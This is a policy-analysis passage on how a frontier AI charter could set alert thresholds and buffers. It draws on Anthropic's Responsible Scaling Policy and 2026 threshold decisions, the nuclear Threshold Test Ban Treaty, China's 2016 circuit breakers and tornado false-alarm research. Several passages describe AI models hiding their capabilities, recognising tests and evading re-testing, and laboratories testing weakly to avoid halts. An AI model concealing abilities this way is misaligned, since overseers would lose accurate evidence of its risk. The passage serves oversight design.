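Later versions restored little of the old commitment. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of risk reports. The latest version listed on Anthropic's policy page in December 2026 is 3.4, which took effect in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in that version that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It makes a firmer promise for the situation where Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.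 The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### Which tests can still rule danger out

By 2026, few of Anthropic's quick tests could show that a new model was below a threshold. The company increasingly relied on expert judgement, surveys and long-term trends.

| Question | Main evidence | Anthropic's conclusion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help novices make known biological or chemical weapons? | Knowledge tests and trials with people | It treats its leading models as able to |
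| Can it replace rare experts in designing new weapons? | Experts trying to get useful help from the model | Not yet, but with growing uncertainty |
| Can it replace all of Anthropic's research staff? | Comparisons with staff and their work | Not yet |
| Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress? | Trends across models, and forecasts | Threshold met in November, based on expectations |

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic later judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 also fell short of the threshold, and said it had released that model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

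MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the finding for Mythos 5.1, points out that the finding depends mostly on human testers, who may have included fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. By the earlier calculation for repeated failures, if ten experts tried and all failed, as many as 26% of similar experts might still succeed, at 95% confidence. With three experts, the upper bound is 63%. Experts can learn more from a long session than a pass-or-fail result shows, but a few people cannot represent every group that might try.

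The tests of AI research ability have also lost much of their value. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, meaning it scored too high for the tests to distinguish it from a more capable model. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Employees see how a model performs on real work, which a benchmark may miss, but the two states in a joint project might not accept the opinions of staff who want the project to continue. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had also saturated by August 2026, and the company was less confident than before in rating the risk as low.

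Outside testers did not fully replace the lost evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

Models might also hide what they can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that the company may underestimate both these capabilities and how often models recognise tests.

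### The alarm over AI research in November 2026

Anthropic's policy sets two ways to cross the AI research threshold. Either models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI capabilities could improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Twice the rate means two normal years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example that if effective compute would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, doubled progress would make it grow 81-fold.

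In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

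These methods are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's separate October estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3, and Mowshowitz reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Under a charter without a buffer, the parties would be left arguing over a few hundredths, because the threshold is well inside the margin of error.

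In a prospectus filed on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it declared the threshold met. It based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that the evidence for acceleration lags behind the research that causes it, so a company that waits for proof could decide too late. But Anthropic kept METR from publishing the forecasts behind the declaration, so outsiders cannot check them, and it is too soon to say whether Anthropic was right.

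The policy's plan for this threshold calls for security research, records of all critical AI development, and tests of the models' behaviour, but does not list a delay in training. Anthropic went beyond this plan on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*). The company asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve their successors.

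### Why these alarms are a poor guide to false halts

A company can more easily act on uncertain tests when a false alarm would do little harm. Anthropic says it put the 2025 protections in place at a reasonable cost to its operations. If Opus 4 was in fact harmless, the company lost some money and blocked some legitimate questions from customers. The joint laboratory would have lost months of training over a similar false alarm, so its delegates might demand much stronger evidence before accepting an alert. The companies' willingness to act on uncertain tests therefore does not show that states would do the same.

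The companies also set the thresholds, chose most of the tests and decided what the results meant. Their published alarms cannot be used to estimate how often they missed a crossing, because an unnoticed crossing produces no alarm. Anthropic admitted that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards, so late detection does happen, but this one case doesn't show how often.

The six-week delay of November 2026 comes closest to a halt. In the earlier example, allowing for uncertainty in the tests brought a halt forward by an average of 6.6 months, more than four times the length of this delay. Anthropic also delayed voluntarily and could end the delay without anyone else's consent.

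## What false halts and missed crossings do to trust in a charter

Unlike a company's voluntary delay, a charter has to hold two states to a halt that one of them may dislike. They will accept it only if they believe that an alert will stop training (trust in enforcement) and that a stop means the model is close to the danger line (trust in the warning).

A state that has given up its own frontier programme for the joint laboratory mainly needs to trust enforcement, because its restraint is wasted if its partner would keep training after an alert. The ministries that pay for idle computers and the engineers who have to stop work need to trust the warning.

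Either kind of trust can exist without the other. A reader could accept everything Anthropic's old policy said about danger and still doubt, as Williams and Freund did, that the company would pause. A laboratory might obey every alert for years while its staff came to see alerts as a nuisance. Overstating a promise can also reduce trust. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments when it dropped its promise to pause, although an escape clause had always made that promise conditional.

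### How a wide buffer affects each kind of trust

A wide buffer can damage trust in the warning first. In the earlier example, where one tested model in ten was at the danger line, 77% of halts were false. Inspectors can keep testing a halted model, so the delegates would often learn within months that it had been well short of the line. After two or three such findings, the state that pays more of the costs would probably ask for a higher alert threshold.

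Trust in enforcement also suffers. If the other state agrees to move the threshold, both learn that it can be moved when a halt is burdensome enough. If the other state refuses, its partner may suspect that it simply wants a delay, perhaps so that its weaker national programme can catch up.

The suspicion could be justified. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting any condition under which states might relax a limit on AI training, whatever the condition's purpose. Finke also expects that others might try to keep the limit in place after it was safe to lift it.

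A wide buffer can also build trust. It halts a model while staff can still shut it down in the ordinary way, and each halt gives the two states evidence that the procedure works, which they lack if the charter has never halted anything. Even a false halt can therefore raise trust in enforcement while lowering trust in the warning.

A wide buffer also makes a public missed crossing less likely. If a model scored below the alert threshold, continued training and then broke into a company's network, the delegates would have to doubt every earlier decision to continue. One such event would probably hurt the charter more than several false halts. But a missed crossing, unlike a halt, can go unnoticed for months, so a charter with a narrow buffer may look well designed until it fails.

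### The 150-kiloton limit

For 16 years, the United States and the Soviet Union observed a limit on nuclear tests that neither could check well from abroad. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report to Congress, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, the US government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100.

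With errors that large, legal tests often appear to exceed the limit. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should measure above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union carried out 20 such tests, there was a 92% chance that at least one would measure 225 kilotons or more.

The negotiators had also foreseen that a bomb could explode with more force than its designers intended. The two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. In 1976, Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* instructed the US ambassador not to commit to any particular size of breach. It also confirmed that the United States would keep designing tests for yields of up to 150 kilotons. The Americans thus left no margin below the limit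 and relied on the understanding to excuse an occasional overshoot. The understanding did not cover errors in measuring a test's yield from abroad.

In December 1985, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The following July, Gordon (1986) reported in the New York Times that the CIA had found earlier estimates of Soviet yields too high and had changed its method. In early 1987, Reagan still let the finding of a likely violation stand in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department, while officials continued to review how they estimated yields.

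Geology explains much of the error. Scientists had learned to estimate yields from seismic signals largely by studying tests in Nevada, where hot rock beneath the site absorbs much of the energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves strongly, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on a failure to correct properly for this difference.

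Later evidence mostly cleared the Soviet Union. About 10 of its more than 200 tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, but so did a similar number of American tests estimated the same way. In September 1988, American specialists measured a Soviet explosion at the test site. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the same explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic data alone, very close to the on-site result. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major violation but not a few slight ones, though it doubted that these would have had a military purpose.

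The mistaken alarms did political damage. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported sceptics' view that a factor-of-two uncertainty made the treaty basically unverifiable. The Senate withheld consent to ratification, at least partly because of doubts about measurement. Ratification would have started an exchange of test data that could have reduced those doubts. Yet both governments considered themselves bound by the limit throughout, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association.

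So a limit can survive years of false accusations, at least when it is easy to obey. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that tests below 150 kilotons met most of the Soviet Union's needs. The Federation of American Scientists argued that suspected breaches near the limit mattered little compared with the megaton tests that the treaty prevented. By contrast, a long halt at a frontier AI laboratory would be expensive, and going slightly past its danger line might matter a great deal.

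The comparison with AI fails in other ways too. Each government knew roughly how powerful its own bombs were, but neither founder of the joint laboratory knows what its model can do. Seismic estimates of Soviet tests were too high, while capability tests more often underestimate a model. Repeated nuclear tests also helped to expose cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment put the chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 kilotons or less at under 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening three times in a row at roughly 1 in 64,000. But a model whose capabilities are hard to elicit may be underestimated in every test.

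The treaty's 150-kiloton limit suggests one way to avoid false accusations, which is to require a reading well above the limit before alleging a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a measured yield of 160 kilotons to driving at 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, for which the police do not write tickets. It thought a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would be needed to conclude that a violation was likely. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a legal 150-kiloton test would still measure above 190 about a quarter of the time. With the factor of 1.3 that scientists achieved in Nevada, it would do so about 4% of the time.

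This margin lay above the limit and protected the country under suspicion. A safety buffer protects everyone else, because it lies below the danger line. The charter could provide both protections if an alert stopped training without implying that anyone had broken a rule.

The verification rules of 1990 went some way in this direction. They kept the limit at 150 kilotons but let each side inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons, and measure the shock wave on site for tests above 50. To hide an illegal test, a cheater now had to make it look like one of about 35 kilotons instead of 150. The 35-kiloton threshold was in effect a very wide buffer, but crossing it led to a visit from foreign inspectors rather than a halt, so neither side lost much when a legal test triggered it.

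### Four trading days in January 2016

China tried a rule with much harsher consequences. From 1 January 2016, its stock market had circuit breakers, automatic halts meant to calm trading during a sharp fall or rise. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

| Date | 5% halt | 7% halt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
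| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

The second time, the market was open for only 12 minutes before the first halt, and it reached the 7% limit about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January. The market had lost more than 10% of its value in four trading days.

Many commentators blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders sell early because they fear being locked in, which helps trigger the halt. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which prices swing more violently as the market nears the limit, making a halt more likely. Their data supported the model's predictions. But they found that circuit breakers can make investors better or worse off overall, so the magnet effect alone does not show that markets should go without them.

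Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for the effect minute by minute in the market for index futures (contracts on the index's future value). As the index fell towards the 5% limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, but further falls did not, and ordinary volatility did not rise. Jumps occurred in 1.60% of minutes under the rule, compared with 0.48% during the ten trading days before it. In a separate period without circuit breakers, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered one, nearness to the trigger level had no significant effect on jumps.

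The figure of 1.60% rests on only ten jumps, so the threefold increase is rough. Other studies had different results, partly because they looked at different stages of the fall. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% limits, a stage that Jian and colleagues left out. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a strong one in a small group of shares that had their own daily price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts made the market slower to settle on new prices and more volatile. Overall, the evidence suggests some rush to sell before the first halt, but not that selling accelerates throughout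 the fall.

A laboratory near its alert threshold might also rush to finish a training stage before the next test, or to use the model for research while it still had permission. A halt of several months gives a stronger reason to hurry than a 15-minute trading halt. But a stock market has many traders, each afraid that the others will sell first, while the joint laboratory has one management and resident inspectors. A cap on how far training may go between full tests would stop most of the rush.

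China's rule was also easier to judge than an AI halt, because nobody disputed that the index had fallen 5%, and it was enforced automatically. It failed because few people believed that stopping the market helped, and because the regulators who made the rule could cancel it overnight. Hui Chen, lead author of the mathematical study, told MIT Sloan that the rule was "clearly not a successful experiment", but asked whether a different design could have prevented the failure. A charter that needs both states' consent to change would at least be harder to abandon within a week.

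### Tornado warnings and icy roads

People have much more experience of false alarms about the weather. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, because the harm from the extra false alarms would roughly cancel out the benefit of the extra warnings.

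LeClerc and Joslyn tested the idea experimentally in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and the advice they received was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, improving both people's decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

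A 2019 survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States by Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no cry-wolf effect. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. Surveys depend on what people say they do. Casualty figures record what happened, but comparing them between areas can also pick up differences in housing or habits that the researchers did not measure. The cry-wolf effect is probably real in some settings and too small to notice in others.

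The earlier example shows how far obedience to alerts would have to fall before a wider buffer stopped fewer dangerous models than a narrow one. Widening the buffer from 1 doubling to 2.645 raised detection at the danger line from 50% to 95%. Suppose the parties obey every alert under the narrow buffer but only a share *c* of alerts under the wide one. The wide buffer still stops more dangerous models as long as 0.95*c* is greater than 0.50, so *c* could fall to about 53%. Widening the buffer again to 3.33 doublings raises detection only to 99%, and a further drop in obedience of slightly more than 4% would cancel that gain. False alarms are therefore a weak argument against a buffer of moderate width, and a much stronger one against widening it further for the last few points of detection.

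The weather figures are hard to apply to treaty parties. Each family decides for itself whether to spend a few minutes in the basement, whereas a charter stops training by default, so ignoring an alert takes a deliberate and visible act. But a laboratory, unlike a storm, has a stake in whether the alert goes off.

### The reward for testing less

A laboratory that halts pays for the halt itself, while the danger it avoids would have fallen on everyone. It also has some control over how hard it looks for danger. Suppose a halt would cost the laboratory $1 billion, and two months of careful elicitation would raise the chance of an alert from 20% to 50%. Careful testing then costs it an extra $300 million on average, before it has paid a single tester. If a later audit would catch weak testing one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion to remove the temptation. (These numbers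 are invented.)

This can happen without anyone lying. Managers can give the testers one week instead of eight, or accept the first plateau in the scores. They can also test honestly and then argue that the result is not a crossing.

Anthropic gave a version of this reasoning when it revised its policy in 2026. As Williams and Freund report it, higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them, which could have misled the public about the risk. This argument suited Anthropic because it was dropping its commitment, and the incentive does not prove that anyone acted on it. The incentive was not at its strongest during the alarm of May 2025, because the protections that the alarm triggered were affordable.

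A party that wants a halt is tempted to do the opposite and insist on a measurement standard that its rival cannot meet. In 1974, American officials considered a factor-of-two uncertainty good enough to verify the test ban. By 1987, the accepted standard was a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought officials had chosen this figure because it matched an on-site method the administration was then proposing.

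Weak testing can also make the buffer grow. If the laboratory does little elicitation, re-tests will reveal large gaps, and the sizing formula will produce a wider buffer. The wider buffer causes more halts, which gives the laboratory more reason to test weakly. A charter needs rules that make the laboratory better off when its tests improve.

### Four clauses for a charter

#### A published false-halt rate

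Before any false halt occurs, the founders could publish what share of halts they expect to be false. Suppose two delegates see three false halts in a row. One had assumed that 20% of halts would be false, which gives this run a chance of 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the charter looks broken to that delegate. The other had read that 77% would be false, which gives it a chance of 0.77³, or about 46%, so the run seems normal. The nuclear negotiators did something similar when they agreed to tolerate one or two slight breaches a year, though they left "slight" undefined. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment also suggests that people follow advice more readily when they know the odds.

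The best objection to publishing the share of halts that are false is that nobody can check it. Five false halts in a row would occur 27% of the time if 77% of halts were false, and 77% of the time if 95% were. A charter might run for ten years without enough halts to tell these apart. The share also depends on how many tested models are dangerous, which the founders don't know. They could instead publish the chance of halting a model at a stated distance below the line, though opponents of the charter would still quote the least flattering number. Inspectors could check that chance by re-testing both models that triggered a halt and models that never did.

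#### A buffer that shrinks by formula

A charter could recalculate the buffer every year from the record of past elicitation gaps. About 13 points of the joint laboratory's 31-point buffer covered uncertainty. If better testing halved that uncertainty, the buffer would fall to about 24 points and the alert threshold would rise from 49 to 56. The laboratory would have more room to train, but it still could not continue with a model that scored 58.

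The Office of Technology Assessment described a similar approach for nuclear tests. The two countries could start with a 10-kiloton limit, which seismologists could already monitor well, but install a network designed for 1 or 2 kilotons. They could then lower the limit as they gained experience with the network. In both cases the rule changes when measurement improves, without either side having to win a new argument about the other's intentions.

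A formula accounts only for errors that inspectors have found. If a new model hid its abilities well, its re-tests would show a small, consistent gap, and the buffer would shrink while the real gap grew. A laboratory that chose which models to re-test could also pick the predictable ones. Finke describes a general trade-off between conditions that are easy to verify and conditions that accurately reflect the risk, and would give accuracy more weight for states that fear AI as they once feared nuclear war. The charter could let the formula widen the buffer automatically but require a second check before narrowing it, such as recovering abilities that another team had planted in the model.

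#### No changes during an alert

A third clause would freeze the threshold, the tasks and the scoring rules from the moment of an alert until the inspectors finished their work. The parties would then have to argue about thresholds before they knew which side the answer would favour. A freeze would also prevent a repeat of what happened in China, where regulators were able to cancel their rule the day after it stopped the market. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had a related worry in 1990. A joint commission could amend the new rules for nuclear inspections, and the committee wanted any change to the essential rules to require the Senate's consent.

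Sometimes an alert reveals that the test is faulty. If the model had seen the answers in its training data, a freeze on changes would prolong a halt that both states knew to be a mistake. The charter could let inspectors correct a score but forbid anyone to move the threshold, but then a laboratory facing a long halt would present every complaint as a correction. A laboratory might also press for a higher threshold when it expects an alert soon, so all changes should take effect only after a delay.

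A more serious objection is that a state that cannot change the rule may leave. Finke warns that an agreement that leaves states too little sovereignty makes violations more likely, and recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the parties would want time to respond if an outsider started building one. If the halt stayed in force during the notice period, a state would gain little by leaving over an alert that a closer test lasting two months might well overturn.

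#### Outside testers

The clause that deals most directly with weak testing gives the tests to outsiders, who choose the methods and the amount of effort and would not bear the losses from a halt. Reviewing a laboratory's procedures is not enough, because it can follow every one and still run a test that is too easy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, provides for a third party to review each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, which would not rule out a weak test.

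Inspectors may raise too many alerts, however, because the world would blame them for a missed crossing, while hardly anyone outside the laboratory would blame them for a false halt. They can also take secrets back to their own countries. In 1990, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence supported on-site monitoring but warned that Soviet intelligence would try to exploit the inspections. Inspectors at an AI laboratory would see techniques worth far more to a rival than a nuclear test site's geology.

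The charter could reduce the bias by having two teams, one from each state, test separate copies of the model and submit their scores before seeing each other's. If one team reported 58 and the other 74, the inspectors would know that the higher-scoring team had tried harder or found a better method, and the delegates could ask for the records. Two teams would cost twice as much, and both could miss the same hidden ability, in which case their similar scores would give both states unwarranted confidence.
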